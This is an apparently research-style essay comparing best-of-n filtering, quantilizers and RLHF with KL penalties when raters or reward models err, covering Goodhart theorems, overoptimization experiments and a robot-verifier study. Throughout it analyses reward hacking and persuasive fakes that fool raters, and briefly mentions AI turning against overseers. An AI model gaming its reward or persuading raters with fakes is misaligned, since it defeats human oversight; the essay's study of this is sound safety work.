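One can turn Shlegeris's remark about the joint distribution into a calculation. Suppose a method multiplies each text's base probability by a weight that depends only on the text's score. Two texts with the same score keep their relative odds, so the mix of good and bad texts at each score is the same as in the base distribution. A filter on the score, best-of-n, a quantilizer and the optimum p* all work this way. They differ only in how much probability they give to each score.

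Let m(s) be the average quality of base texts with score s. After any of these methods, average quality is the average of m(s) over the new scores. If m is a straight line, two methods that reach the same average score also reach the same average quality. If m turns down at high scores, the method that puts more weight on those scores produces lower average quality. Davidad was therefore right that filtering preserves correlations, but reinforcement learning also preserves them when it reaches the exact optimum of the penalized objective.

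Training that doesn't reach the optimum is different, as Jenner showed with an example. Let score and quality both follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, with a correlation of 0.5 between them. The highest-scoring of 1,000 samples has an average score of about 3.2. Since average quality at a given score is half that score, its average quality is about 1.6. Training could instead shift the mean score to 3.2 and change nothing else, which would leave average quality at 0.

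Jenner didn't know which kind of change RLHF makes, but we can work out which one a KL penalty favors. If training moves the mean score by a and the mean quality by b without changing the spread or the correlation ρ, the KL divergence is

(a² − 2ρab + b²) / [2(1 − ρ²)].

For a = 3.24, this is 7.0 nats when b = 0 but only 5.2 nats when b = 1.62. High scores with average quality are rarer in the base distribution than high scores with high quality, so producing them takes a larger change. For a given a, the formula has its minimum at b = ρa, the quality that best-of-n gives, so the penalty helps preserve quality even though the reward doesn't include it.

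If the developer removes the penalty, both changes earn the same reward. The outcome then depends on which change is easier for training to make, and the developer can't determine this from the raters' scores or the correlation in the base distribution.

### When training changes the mix of abilities

Sam Marks, working with Eric Neyman and Drake Thomas, built an example in which training does much worse than filtering. A model has three parts. Part A tries to be both true and persuasive, part B only true, and part C only persuasive. Their outputs a, b and c are random numbers, and the model combines them using weights that add up to one. The example leaves the numbers open, so let the weights be 0.5, 0.2 and 0.3, the average outputs 1, 1 and 2, and each variance 1. Then

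truth = 0.5a + 0.2b,

persuasiveness = 0.5a + 0.3c.

On average, truth is 0.7 and persuasiveness is 1.1. To find how truth changes with persuasiveness, we divide their covariance by the variance of persuasiveness. They share only the term 0.5a, so the covariance is 0.5² = 0.25. The variance is 0.5² + 0.3² = 0.34. Conditioning on a persuasiveness of 2 therefore gives an average truth of

0.7 + (0.25/0.34) × (2 − 1.1) ≈ 1.36.

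The formula printed in Marks's comment leaves out a square and would give 1.26. With either formula, asking for more persuasiveness raises truth, and about one sample in 16 is at least this persuasive.

Now suppose reinforcement learning can change only the three weights. Part C adds the most persuasiveness per unit of weight, so training gives it all the weight. Average persuasiveness is then 2, as before, but average truth falls to 0.

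The result depends on which part is most persuasive. If we swap the average persuasiveness of A and C, so that A has 2 and C has 1, training gives all the weight to A, and truth and persuasiveness both average 2. Conditioning on a persuasiveness of 2 gives an average truth of only 1.71, so training is now the better method, even though raters still reward only persuasiveness.

Paul Christiano objected that the trained model can't produce the conditional distribution at all. The probabilities it assigns have to add up to one, so it can become more persuasive in one way only by giving up something else. Filtering avoids this limit by drawing many samples and picking the best. Christiano argued that with a KL penalty, such a limit is the only possible source of a mismatch between the two methods. Without a penalty, the result depends on the details of training, though he thought the two seemed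 quite similar in practice.

Marks replied that even unrestricted weights wouldn't let the model produce the conditional distribution, because it can only combine the outputs of three fixed parts. Marks was more worried about how the example limits the weights, and Christiano shared that worry. The idea behind the limit is that a model's abilities compete. It can't write an economics paper both as an honest economist and as a deceptive agent who writes economics to gain influence. But nobody knows how strictly abilities compete inside a real network. Suppose instead that each weight can rise to one without lowering the others, and that B's weight stays at 0.2 because the reward doesn't depend on it. Training then raises persuasiveness to 3 and, instead of destroying truth, raises it from 0.7 to 1.2. Conditioning on a persuasiveness of 3 would still do better, with an average truth of 2.1,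 but only about one sample in 1,800 is that persuasive.

The example also shows why people train models at all. If C's average output were 5 instead of 2, a trained model would be that persuasive on average, while a filter would need about 7.5 million samples to find one such text.

Marks doubted that the example explains the failures researchers see in RLHF. Best-of-n fails with real reward models but not in the example. Marks drew a narrower lesson from it, that training strengthens whatever in the model causes high scores, while filtering depends only on what correlates with them.

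### One badly overrated sentence

LawrenceC gave a case in which the KL penalty itself is the problem. In it, a model can write a million ordinary sentences, with rewards spread evenly from 0 to 100, and one bad sentence with a mistaken reward of 100,000, all equally probable. Conditioning on a reward above 99 keeps about 10,000 ordinary sentences, with an average reward of 99.5, and the bad one, so the output is bad about one time in 10,000. Best-of-n with n = 100 does about as well, since 100 draws include the bad sentence about one time in 10,000.

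In the penalized optimum, the bad sentence has a weight of exp(100,000/β), while the ordinary ones together have a weight of about a million times exp(50/β) when β is large. The bad sentence makes up less than half of the output only if

99,950 / β < ln(1,000,000) ≈ 13.8,

which requires a β above about 7,200. A penalty that strong leaves the ordinary sentences almost untouched. Their average reward rises by about their variance divided by β, or 833/7,200, which is roughly 0.1. To make the bad sentence as rare as it is under conditioning, β has to be about 21,700, and the ordinary average then rises by only 0.04. No setting of the penalty both improves the ordinary sentences noticeably and keeps the bad one rare.

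The two methods are still equivalent here. Adding a constant to every reward doesn't change the optimum, so we can subtract 100,000 from each reward and read exp(r(x)/β) as an approval rate. Training then has the same optimum as conditioning on approval from an imaginary rater that nobody would have chosen. With β = 1,000, this rater always approves the bad sentence and approves even the best ordinary one less than once in 10⁴³ readings.

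The remedy is to limit the reward. If every reward above 100 counts as 100, the optimal policy with β = 1 returns the bad sentence about one time in 10,000 and gives the ordinary ones an average reward of 99, much like the filter. A yes-or-no verdict already has this limit, because no text can do better than certain approval. LawrenceC's example is therefore a strong argument against unlimited scores but a weaker one against reinforcement learning.

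Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues (2026), in *How to post-train on a surrogate*, give a general version. The base model writes a bad output with a small probability ε, and an automated judge wrongly gives bad outputs a reward that is γ higher than the reward for good ones. In the notation used here, bad outputs make up more than half of the optimum once

γ / β > ln[(1 − ε)/ε].

Halving ε adds only about 0.7 to the right side, so making bad outputs rarer in the base model offers little protection. Their rarity also makes the judge's flaw harder to notice. If good outputs are truly worth 0 and bad ones −1, the judge's average squared error on the base model's outputs is ε(1 + γ)². With ε at one in a million and γ = 1, this error is 0.000004, so a developer who checked the judge on ordinary samples would find it almost perfect.

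Dandapanthula and colleagues also proved, for this model with many different bad outputs, that labels on ordinary samples can leave most of the error in place. Testing on ordinary samples prepares us much better for filtering than for training, because a filter that keeps one text in a hundred can make a bad output at most a hundred times as common, which here is one in 10,000.

### Measured comparisons

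The best-known comparison is *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022), which applied best-of-n and reinforcement learning to GPT-3 models with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters. A gold model with 6 billion parameters stood in for the human, and the proxies had between 3 million and 3 billion. The reinforcement learning had no explicit KL penalty, except in one set of runs.

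For both methods, the gold score first rose and then fell as the proxy score went up. With d as the square root of the KL divergence, the results fitted

best-of-n: gold score = d(a − b d),

reinforcement learning: gold score = d(a − b log d),

with different constants a and b for each method. The formulas imply that best-of-n loses all its gains at four times the KL divergence of its peak, and reinforcement learning at about 7.4 times. For best-of-n, the divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n, so it grows slowly. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula from results up to n = 1,000, or about 6 nats, and it then correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000, or about 10 nats.

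Reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-n to get the same improvement. Gao and colleagues warn against concluding that it is therefore more dangerous, because a model can change a lot in ways unrelated to the score. When they compared the methods at the same proxy score, the results were much more similar. Reinforcement learning started with a larger gap between proxy and gold scores, but its gold score later peaked higher than that of best-of-n. Shlegeris cited this similarity in the 2022 discussion but said it should not change anyone's mind much about the long term.

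An explicit KL penalty helped less than the Gaussian example suggests. It raised the proxy score for a given KL divergence but not the gold score, so it worked like stopping the training early. Hubinger and colleagues concluded that explicit penalties often change little in practice. However, Gao and colleagues thought the result might depend heavily on their training settings. PPO's own limit on each step was also already slowing how fast the model changed in the runs without a penalty.

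The fall in gold score shows that the proxy was not just the gold score plus independent, normally distributed noise. With such noise, the gold score would have kept rising with the proxy, only more slowly. Gao and colleagues attributed most of the decline to unusual texts that the proxy scored inaccurately. Both methods found such texts, which is consistent with Marks's doubt about the three-part model.

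More recent work shows the same pattern with other methods. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) starts from the observation that best-of-n first improves and then gets worse as n grows. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found a similar decline in methods that train on preferences without a separate reward model. With GPT-4's judgments as the gold standard, Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning fitted the results with about half the error of a quadratic curve. Correcting for answer length did not remove the decline and may have made it worse.

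True reward does not always fall as selection gets stronger, though. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) distinguishes four possibilities: true reward can rise throughout, rise and then fall, fall and then rise, or fall from the start. Which one occurs depends on how the proxy and the true reward are related, as Shlegeris had argued.

Aouad and colleagues came closest to testing the theoretical optimum. They drew 8,192 answers to each of 128 prompts and compared best-of-n with the distribution p*, which they approximated by reweighting the same answers. The best gold score grew with the amount of preference data in almost the same way under both methods. With their smallest proxy and noise-free labels, the predicted curve explained 99.2 percent of the variation for best-of-n and 99.1 percent for reweighting. This supports the claim that the two targets behave alike,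 but reweighting a fixed pool can't produce an answer that the base model didn't generate. Aouad and colleagues left training actual models to future work.

These experiments all use an automated gold standard, so none of them tests for outputs that persuade people without being good. Gao and colleagues name this as their main limitation. They also thought their models were too weak to manipulate the proxy on purpose, and they advised caution about applying the results to stronger models.

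The reading experiment by Wen and colleagues allows a rough comparison of filtering and RLHF with human raters. In one version of the task, about 52 percent of the original answers were right. Keeping only the answers that one evaluator approved would have raised this to about 60 percent, based on the approval rates estimated earlier. RLHF with a reward model barely changed accuracy. This comparison is biased toward filtering, because the training code was faulty and the filter would have used human verdicts directly instead of a reward model. A fair test would bring a filtered model and a properly trained one to the same approval rate with fresh raters, then compare how often each is right.

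### Where the two methods fail differently

Filtering has a milder effect than reinforcement learning mainly on tricks that are rare in the base distribution. Best-of-n can return a text only if it is among the n draws, so no text becomes more than n times as probable as before. A filter makes a text at most 1/P(approved) times as probable. In the earlier example, where about 1.1 percent of texts win one approval, a kind of trick with a base probability of one in a billion stays below one in ten million, even if the raters approve it every time. Reinforcement learning has no such limit unless the developer restricts both the reward and the penalty.

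LawrenceC pointed out that reinforcement learning regularly finds texts that the base model would produce with a probability below e⁻³⁰, or about one in 10¹³. Nobody will ever draw that many samples, but LawrenceC added that the best of 10¹³ samples would not be clearly safe either. Much of the safety of filtering comes from the compute that sampling requires, which keeps people from selecting very hard.

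The limit gives little protection against common fakes. If a tenth of the convincing texts in the base distribution are fakes and raters can't tell them from the real ones, a tenth of the texts that a filter returns will be fakes, and so will a tenth of those from a model trained to the matching optimum. Honest mistakes that experts tend to miss are probably common fakes in this sense, so conditioning and well-controlled training will probably let them through about equally often.

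When imitations far outnumber good work, choosing between conditioning on approval and training for it hardly matters for someone who reads a single output. In the earlier example of a famous open problem, there were 1,000 convincing imitations for every real solution, so either method almost always returns an imitation. Jenner similarly argued that even if RLHF is worse in theory, a user in this position first has to solve the underlying problem of judging the answers.

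Filtering still has one advantage for users who can later check many outputs with a better test, because about one in a thousand approved texts is the real solution. A trained model may stop writing the real solution altogether, and then the better test can't find it. A model that omits this thousandth of the target but matches the rest is only 0.001 nats from the optimum, so training puts almost no pressure on the model to restore it.

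Shlegeris also gave a reason to prefer training. RLHF probably gets more out of a given model than prompting does, so a user could reach the same performance with a less capable and perhaps less dangerous model. When another commenter didn't see why this made RLHF safer, davidad reconstructed the argument. Models may become useful before they become able to turn against their overseers, and a method that uses more of a model's ability makes it useful sooner. Shah showed that a weaker assumption is enough, namely that RLHF draws out more ability for the user's task without drawing out more for a takeover. Shah added that this is true only on average, so the argument is not a proof.

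The same argument could favor training over filtering, but only if training improves true quality. A filter may need millions of samples to match a trained model's score, but if training raises approval without improving true quality, the user has gained nothing that would justify choosing a weaker model.

Filtering also lets users change their minds. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (Gans, 2026) compares building a user's preferences into training with training a neutral predictor and applying the preferences afterwards. Under certain conditions, applying them afterwards is at least as good for every decision the user might face, because training for one purpose can erase distinctions that another purpose needs. The main proof covers predictions with two possible outcomes, not long texts. In a separate analysis, Gans finds that RLHF helps when the reward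 matches true quality and can amplify the error when it doesn't. Building preferences into training can still be better when people find a neutral prediction too hard to use well.

For a small number of important texts, such as research plans that someone will act on, filtering therefore seems the better choice whenever enough samples pass to make it practical. If the raters turn out to have a flaw, the developer can replace them and filter again from the same base model, whereas a trained model has already learned from the flawed ratings. If the user needs too many texts for filtering, training with a limited reward and a penalty close to the conditional value keeps more of filtering's advantage than ordinary RLHF does. Another commenter, RogerDearnaley, suggested rating existing text or the output of a weaker model, so that training never gives a very capable model practice at persuading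 its raters. Many of those texts would be unlike the ones the capable model writes, so the developer would probably need more ratings.

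## Deciding how hard to select

Anyone who filters a model's outputs by approval has to choose a cutoff. A low cutoff lets through too many ordinary texts, but raising it may favor texts that the raters overrate. Whether average quality keeps rising with the cutoff depends on how often raters make very large errors and on which texts.

### When errors have nothing to do with quality

A text's score is U = V + X, where V is its true quality and X is the raters' error. If the user accepts only texts that score at least t, the average true quality of those texts is E[V | U ≥ t].

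Suppose V is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and X is independent of it. In one case, the error is also normal, with standard deviation 2. In the other, it follows a power law, with P(X > x) = 1/x³ for every x above 1. The average quality of the accepted texts is then:

| Bar t | Normal error | Power-law error |
|---|---|---|
| No bar | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.8 | 1.3 |
| 5 | 1.2 | 0.8 |
| 10 | 2.1 | 0.3 |
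| 100 | 20 | 0.03 |

The power-law error has the smaller standard deviation of the two, at 0.87, and does less harm at a low bar. But it exceeds 10 in one of every 1,000 texts, while the normal error does so in about three of every ten million. At a bar of 10, nearly every text that passes under the power law is a text of average quality with a huge error.

The difference lies in the tails. An error has a heavy tail if very large values become rare more slowly than under any exponential distribution, so that

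e^(sx) × P(X > x) → ∞ for every s > 0.

Power laws and the lognormal distribution have heavy tails, while the normal distribution has a light one. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves one theorem for heavy-tailed error and another for light-tailed error. Both assume that V and X are independent and that V has a finite mean.

Their Theorem 5 concerns heavy tails. It requires X to be subexponential, a slightly stronger condition than having a heavy tail. If X₁ and X₂ are two independent errors, the condition is

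P(X₁ + X₂ > x) / P(X > x) → 2 as x → ∞,

so when two errors add up to something very large, one of them almost always accounts for it alone. The theorem also requires quality to have a sufficiently lighter tail than error, meaning that t^p × P(V > t) / P(X > t) → 0 for some p > 1. Then

E[V | X + V ≥ t] → E[V] as t → ∞.

Very hard selection therefore returns texts no better on average than unselected ones. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart.

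Theorem 6 concerns errors whose tails are light enough that P(X > t + 1) / P(X > t) → 0, so that each further point of error is ever harder to come by. If quality has no upper limit, then

E[V | X + V ≥ t] → ∞ as t → ∞.

Some error distributions fall between the cases the two theorems cover. If the error X satisfies P(X > x) = e^(−x) and quality is normal as above, a high bar multiplies the probability of quality v by a factor proportional to e^v. This shifts the average quality to 1, and raising the bar further doesn't change it.

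A forum post, *When is Goodhart catastrophic?*, explains the contrast by considering the most likely way to reach a high total. A normal variable that is at least four standard deviations above its mean has less than a 1 percent chance of being at least five above. Extreme values are so rare that the most likely high totals combine a fair amount of quality with a fair amount of error. With heavy tails, one extreme value is more likely than two moderately large ones, so nearly all of the total comes from either quality or error. If quality has the heavier tail, high scores come mostly from quality, and hard selection works.

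Independence also guarantees that selection never lowers the average true quality, V, as *Catastrophic Regressional Goodhart* proves. For any fixed error x, selection keeps only the texts with V ≥ t − x, and removing the lowest values of V can't lower its average. Since this holds for every x, it holds overall.

The first post applies the model to this case, in which someone draws random documents and keeps the alignment proposals that people rate highly. It concludes that raters' errors should have light tails, because nobody knows whether the proposals' quality has a heavy tail.

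Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in two reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters. The larger model's scores for 16,000 responses from Llama 7B-chat were roughly normal. An automated search for token strings that this model would overrate reached a score of 2.24, compared with an average of 0.33, but only with a string to which Llama assigned a probability of about e^(−1340). These results are mild evidence that the scores have light tails, but nobody could isolate the error in the scores without knowing the responses' true quality.

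Human ratings usually have a maximum, and a user who already requires ten out of ten can't be more selective without adding raters. Capping an unlimited score has a similar effect, but Kwa and colleagues point out that financial returns have heavy tails, so a capped reward would give a trading system no incentive to seek enormous gains or avoid enormous losses. Capping might cause the same problem in research, if a few ideas are worth far more than all the rest.

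### When bad texts get the largest errors

Quality fell under hard selection in experiments by Gao and colleagues, but it should have kept improving if reward models have light-tailed errors. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that errors depend on quality. Persuasive fakes are a clear example. A review of *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* makes the same objection to that paper's model. An expert can usually judge a proposal soundly, but a proposal full of skilled manipulation would break the link between the expert's opinion and its quality in a way that looks nothing like random noise.

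Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, worked out two cases without independence. In the first, quality and error are jointly normal with mean 0. Let a be the variance of quality, b the variance of error and c their covariance. For a high bar m,

E[V | U > m] ≈ m × (a + c) / (a + b + 2c).

They assume that quality varies more than error, so a > b. Average quality then rises without limit as selection gets stricter, whatever the covariance between quality and error. Among the accepted texts, though, the correlation between score and quality shrinks in proportion to 1/m. They call this benign because the accepted texts are very good, even though their scores hardly help to rank them.

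If error varies more than quality, the same formula can give the opposite result. With a = 1, b = 4 and c = −1.5, raising the bar by one point lowers average quality by a quarter of a point. But such a score is negatively correlated with quality even among ordinary texts, so a modest test would reveal the problem. The normal model can't describe a score that works well at low bars and fails at higher ones, because in that model a score is either useful at every bar or harmful at every bar.

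Their second case can. Quality is never negative and follows an exponential distribution with an average of 1. With the scale of the errors set to 1, a text of quality v has an error above x with probability

P(X > x | V = v) = exp[−v(x^(b−1) − 1)] for x ≥ 1,

where b now sets how fast large errors become rare. For b = 3, a nearly worthless text with v = 0.01 has a 37 percent chance of an error above 10. For an average text the chance is about one in 10⁴³. Majka and El-Mhamdi show that, for large m,

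E[V | U > m] ≈ 1 / m^(b−1).

At a bar of 20 and b = 3, average quality is about 1/400 of what it would be without selection. At a bar of 10 the formula gives 1/100, but it isn't yet accurate there, and a direct calculation gives 0.14. Most of that 0.14 comes from the roughly 1.3 percent of accepted texts that reach the bar through real quality, and at a bar of 20 there are almost no such texts.

A larger b gives errors a lighter tail and makes quality fall faster, whereas under independence a lighter tail made hard selection safe. Someone who checks only the tail of the raters' errors could therefore draw the wrong conclusion about whether hard selection is safe.

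Kwa and colleagues add a counterexample in which the raters have no bias at any level of quality. Quality is normal with standard deviation 1. Raters judge a text perfectly if its quality is below −1 or above 1. For texts in between, their error is normal with mean 0 and variance 4. If every text had such errors, average quality would rise by a fifth of a point for each point added to the required score. Here it does not rise at this rate, because raters never overrate the excellent texts. A text can reach a score of 10 by having a quality of 10, or by being middling and getting an error of about 9, and the second is far more probable.

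The limit of average quality appears to be 1, not 0 as they state. A middling text of quality v needs an error of t − v to reach a bar of t, so better texts need slightly less error. As t grows, this small advantage comes to favor the best middling texts overwhelmingly. Average quality is 0.57 at a bar of 10 and about 0.9 at a bar of 40. With either limit, average quality stays bounded, and about 16 percent of unselected texts are better than 1. Making the raters more accurate only about excellent work has made very hard selection nearly useless.

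### Capping the share of fakes

A user seldom knows how raters' errors depend on quality. A quantilizer gives a guarantee that doesn't require this knowledge. As Carey (2019), in *How useful is quantilization for mitigating specification-gaming?*, sets out, drawing at random from the top fraction q makes no option more than 1/q times as probable as it was. If fakes have a base frequency of f, then

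share of fakes ≤ f / q.

In the worst case, every fake scores above every other text, so fakes make up f/q of the selected texts. If one text in a million is a fake, at most 0.1 percent of the results are fakes when the user draws from the top thousandth, but all of them could be when the user draws from the top millionth.

*Embedded Agency* (2019) compares this to a large heap of apples with a single rotten one. An apple picked at random is very likely safe, even if nobody can guarantee that any particular apple is, but a procedure that searches for the most extreme apple may find the rotten one every time.

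By the same reasoning, if good texts have a base frequency of g, they make up at most g/q of the results. Getting mostly good work therefore requires q to be below 2g, while guaranteeing that fakes make up less than half of the results requires q to be above 2f. Both conditions can be met only if good work is more common than fakes. In the earlier example, with one excellent text in 1,000 and one fake in 10,000, drawing from the top thousandth limits fakes to 10 percent of the results. For the famous open problem, with one real solution in a billion texts and one imitation in a million, no value of q meets both conditions.

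The main weakness in the case for mild selection is its assumption that finding a way to game a reward takes more optimization than finding the behavior people want. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes this as the motivating intuition. It is plausible for everyday requests but false for requests where imitating success is easier than achieving it. The paper also argues that limited optimization is unlikely to be worth its drawbacks as a safety measure, because it restricts useful planning as much as harmful planning.

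Carey also states the guarantee in terms of value. Suppose the score never understates true quality, and texts in the base distribution lose k points on average to flaws that the score misses. The true average of the quantilizer's results is then at least

(average score in the top fraction q) − k/q.

If the hidden loss is 0.01 points per text and q is 1/100, the results could be one point worse than their scores. If the score can also understate quality, the guarantee weakens or disappears, and plain sampling may have a stronger guarantee.

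Carey approximated quantilizers in three simulated control tasks and games by training agents to imitate the human demonstrations with the highest proxy scores. In all three, these agents did better than agents trained to maximize the proxy, which found tricks such as trapping a pinball between two bumpers. Compared with imitating all the demonstrations, quantilizing did clearly better in only one task, where a simulated robot hops forward, and somewhat worse in the other two.

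Repeated use weakens the guarantee too. MIRI lists repeated games among the settings where ordinary quantilizers behave badly. If a user quantilizes a whole five-step plan with q at one tenth, no plan becomes more than ten times as probable as it was under the base distribution. If the user quantilizes each step separately, a particular sequence of five steps can become 100,000 times as probable. Selecting among finished texts is therefore safer than selecting each paragraph as the model writes it.

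### Selection strength in nats

Like any filter that keeps a fraction q, a quantilizer has a KL divergence of −log q from the base distribution. To derive the formula given earlier for best-of-n, we describe each text by the fraction u of base texts that score below it. The highest of n draws has density n u^(n−1) on this scale, where the base density is 1. The divergence is the average of the logarithm of that ratio,

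log n + (n − 1) E[log u] = log n − (n − 1)/n,

since log u averages −1/n for the highest of n draws. The table compares best-of-n with a quantilizer that draws from the top 1/n, where one text in a million is a fake.

| n | Quantilizer, nats | Best-of-n, nats | Most fakes, quantilizer | Most fakes, best-of-n |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.3 | 1.4 | 0.001% | 0.001% |
| 1,000 | 6.9 | 5.9 | 0.1% | 0.1% |
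| 1,000,000 | 13.8 | 12.8 | 100% | 63% |

At large n, best-of-n selects nearly one nat less strongly than conditioning on the top 1/n of outputs, because about 37 percent of the time none of its n draws falls in that top 1/n.

The formula assumes that ties and repeats are rare. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that, in general, the formula gives only an upper bound on the divergence. If a model has just two equally likely outputs, best-of-n can at most double the probability of the better one, so the divergence never exceeds log 2, or 0.69 nats, while the formula grows without limit as n increases. The formula is nearly exact for long texts, where the same output rarely appears twice among n samples.

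The divergence is an average, so it also understates the largest change in any one text's probability. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) gives bounds for a family of related measures, the Rényi divergences, which put increasing weight on the texts whose probability grew the most. At the extreme of the family, the bound for best-of-n is log n, which matches the n-fold limit described earlier.

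For training, a small divergence guarantees much less. Kwa and colleagues proved that if the score has a heavy tail, a policy can reach an arbitrarily high average score with a divergence arbitrarily close to zero. For example, the power-law error from the first table averages 1.5, and errors above 1,000 have a probability of one in a billion. A policy that makes those errors a million times as probable, or one in 1,000, and otherwise leaves the distribution alone doubles the average error to 3 with a divergence of only 0.013 nats. Best-of-n and quantilizers can't do this, because they limit how much the probability of every text can increase, not only the average increase.

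### Where quality has peaked

The four patterns of true reward described earlier come from a theorem in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, according to which average quality has at most one turning point as n increases. If so, once quality has risen and begun to fall, increasing n further would not raise it again.

The theorem covers any bounded measure of true quality, which seems too broad. Suppose a text is good if it scores between the 90th and 99.9th percentiles, or in the top ten-millionth, and bad otherwise. Best-of-n then returns a good text 10 percent of the time for n = 1, 93 percent for n = 30, 0.1 percent for n = 10,000 and almost always for n = 100 million. Quality has a single peak as n grows if average quality changes direction at most once as the score rises. That assumption is reasonable for many scores, but users should check it.

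The paper's main experiment used a language model with 1.4 billion parameters. The proxies had 44 million parameters and were trained on 10,000 to 80,000 comparisons. An established reward model stood in for true quality. Each proxy scored 12,600 responses to each of 800 prompts. With some proxies, true reward rose and then fell as n grew. Where a proxy's scores conflicted with the true reward throughout, it was best not to select at all.

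Problems with known answers can be graded without a second model as judge. *From Curiosity to Caution* had Llama 3.2 3B answer each problem in three sets up to 512 times, and a reward model picked one response per problem. The first set, GSM8K, contains school arithmetic word problems, the second contains harder mathematics, and the third mixes difficult reasoning tasks. The figures are percentages of correct answers.

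| Problems | Reward model, best n | Reward model, n = 512 | With penalty, n = 512 | Penalty alone, n = 512 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3 | 71.5 | 81.1 | 80.3 |
| MATH-500 | 11.5 | 8.5 | 10.1 | 11.9 |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 17.3 | 1.7 | 11.0 | 22.1 |

On the reasoning tasks, hard selection destroyed nearly all of the accuracy that milder selection had achieved.

The penalty in the table lowers the scores of unfamiliar responses. A small network learns to predict the reward model's internal features on ordinary responses to GSM8K problems. Its prediction error on a new response measures how unusual that response is, and the method subtracts a multiple of this error from the score. A long, wrong solution to a laundry problem had the highest reward of 1,000 responses before the penalty and ranked 996th after it.

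On the two harder sets, using the penalty alone, which means choosing the most ordinary response, worked better than combining it with the reward model. The reward model was evidently making the selection worse. Some of the gain may come from formatting, since the penalty favors answers laid out in the usual way, and the laundry solution was laid out differently.

This remedy suits errors that look strange. A proof with one subtle gap looks like any other proof, so the penalty would hardly lower its score. A sound proof by a new method, however, might lose points for its novelty, which is a serious drawback for someone who wants original research.

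The most detailed account of how selection goes wrong comes from robotics. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking* (Khattar, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studied a model that turns camera images and written instructions into the movements of a simulated robot arm. At each step the model proposed up to 75 short sequences of movements, and a simulator, acting as the verifier, scored them for progress and safety. Khattar and colleagues either added noise of about ten centimeters to the verifier's predicted positions of objects, or made its simulated arm respond too weakly or too strongly. Because they had introduced these errors themselves, they could score every chosen movement again without them.

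Averaged over all 60 test cases and all three verifier errors, going from one proposal to 75 raised the rate of safe completion from 43.8 to 47.0 percent, compared with 49.8 percent for a perfect verifier. Violations of safety rules fell from 10.3 to 9.1 percent with the faulty verifiers and to 4.5 percent with the perfect one. The errors took away about half of the gain in completion and most of the gain in safety, but selection was still worth doing.

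Results were much worse on some groups of tasks. On one set involving contact with people, safe completion fell from 82 to 70 percent as the number of proposals rose from 30 to 75, and violations rose from 10 to 18 percent. On a task of handing over a soda, completion fell from 50 percent with five proposals to 10 percent with 75. Khattar and colleagues chose these cases because they showed the effect strongly, and each soda figure comes from only ten attempts, so chance probably explains part of the decline.

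Their count of missed dangers is better evidence. They took decisions for which they had saved all 75 proposals, discarded every proposal that the verifier predicted to be unsafe, and picked the one with the best progress score from the first n. With five proposals, the pick was actually unsafe in 95 decisions. With 75, it was unsafe in 161. The verifier had missed the danger in all of these picks, so they are the equivalent of persuasive fakes, and applying the same verifier's safety predictions more strictly can't remove them.

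### Softer selection

With best-of-n, a single overrated text among the n samples can decide the result. Soft best-of-n draws the same n samples but picks among them at random, with

P(pick text i) ∝ exp(λ × score of i).

At λ = 0, every sample is equally likely to be chosen, so the method is equivalent to sampling once from the base distribution. As λ grows, it approaches ordinary best-of-n.

As an example, take 100 samples that include one fake with a score of 3, ten good texts with scores of 2.5, and 89 ordinary texts with scores of 0. The chance of returning each kind is:

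| λ | Good | Fake | Ordinary |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 1% | 89% |
| 1 | 53% | 9% | 39% |
| 2 | 75% | 20% | 5% |
| 4 | 57% | 42% | 0% |
| Best-of-n | 0% | 100% | 0% |

Soft selection helps here because the good texts outnumber the fakes and score nearly as well. If there were ten fakes and one good text with the same scores, soft selection would still return mostly fakes at any λ that excludes the ordinary texts.

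*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* tested this on 60,000 responses to one prompt. The score matched true quality except among the top few percent of responses, where quality fell as the score rose. Even when the score was misleading for only the top 5 percent, a well-chosen λ gave about 10 percent more true reward than best-of-n once n reached about 50.

In the robot study, the gains were smaller but covered all 60 cases. With 75 proposals, soft selection raised safe completion from 48.7 to 53.0 percent and lowered violations from 7.8 to 5.2 percent when the arm in the verifier's simulation responded too weakly. Safe completion rose from 47.8 to 52.2 percent when the simulated arm responded too strongly, and by only 1.3 points when positions were noisy. These are the better results among four settings of λ, and the best setting differed between the errors, so a user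 who had to fix λ in advance would probably see somewhat smaller gains.

Khattar and colleagues also adjusted the verifier's weights on safety and progress, using saved decisions with correct scores. On the tasks involving people, this removed the decline, and safe completion rose from 80 to 86 percent as the number of proposals increased from 30 to 75. On held-out cases, the adjustment changed little for one error and worsened both safety and completion for another.

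In another variant, the user sets n to one plus a number drawn from a Poisson distribution, takes n samples and returns the best. When scores are expressed as percentiles, the result is within 0.007 nats of the optimum of reinforcement learning with a KL penalty. The user can therefore see the effect of a weaker or stronger penalty by sampling, without training a model for each setting.

### Choosing n from a small trusted sample

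To find the best n for a particular task, a user needs some texts with both an ordinary score and a trustworthy judgment of quality. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* describes a procedure called HedgeTune. It converts the scores to percentiles u, treats quality as a function r(u), and looks for the n at which average quality stops rising, where

∫ r(u) (1 + n log u) u^(n−1) du = 0, with u running from 0 to 1.

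A user can do nearly the same with a spreadsheet. Beirami and colleagues show that best-of-n returns a text with probability Fⁿ − Gⁿ, where F is the share of base texts that score no higher than it and G the share that score lower. In a sample of M texts ranked from the lowest score to the highest, the text in place i therefore gets a weight of

(i/M)ⁿ − ((i − 1)/M)ⁿ.

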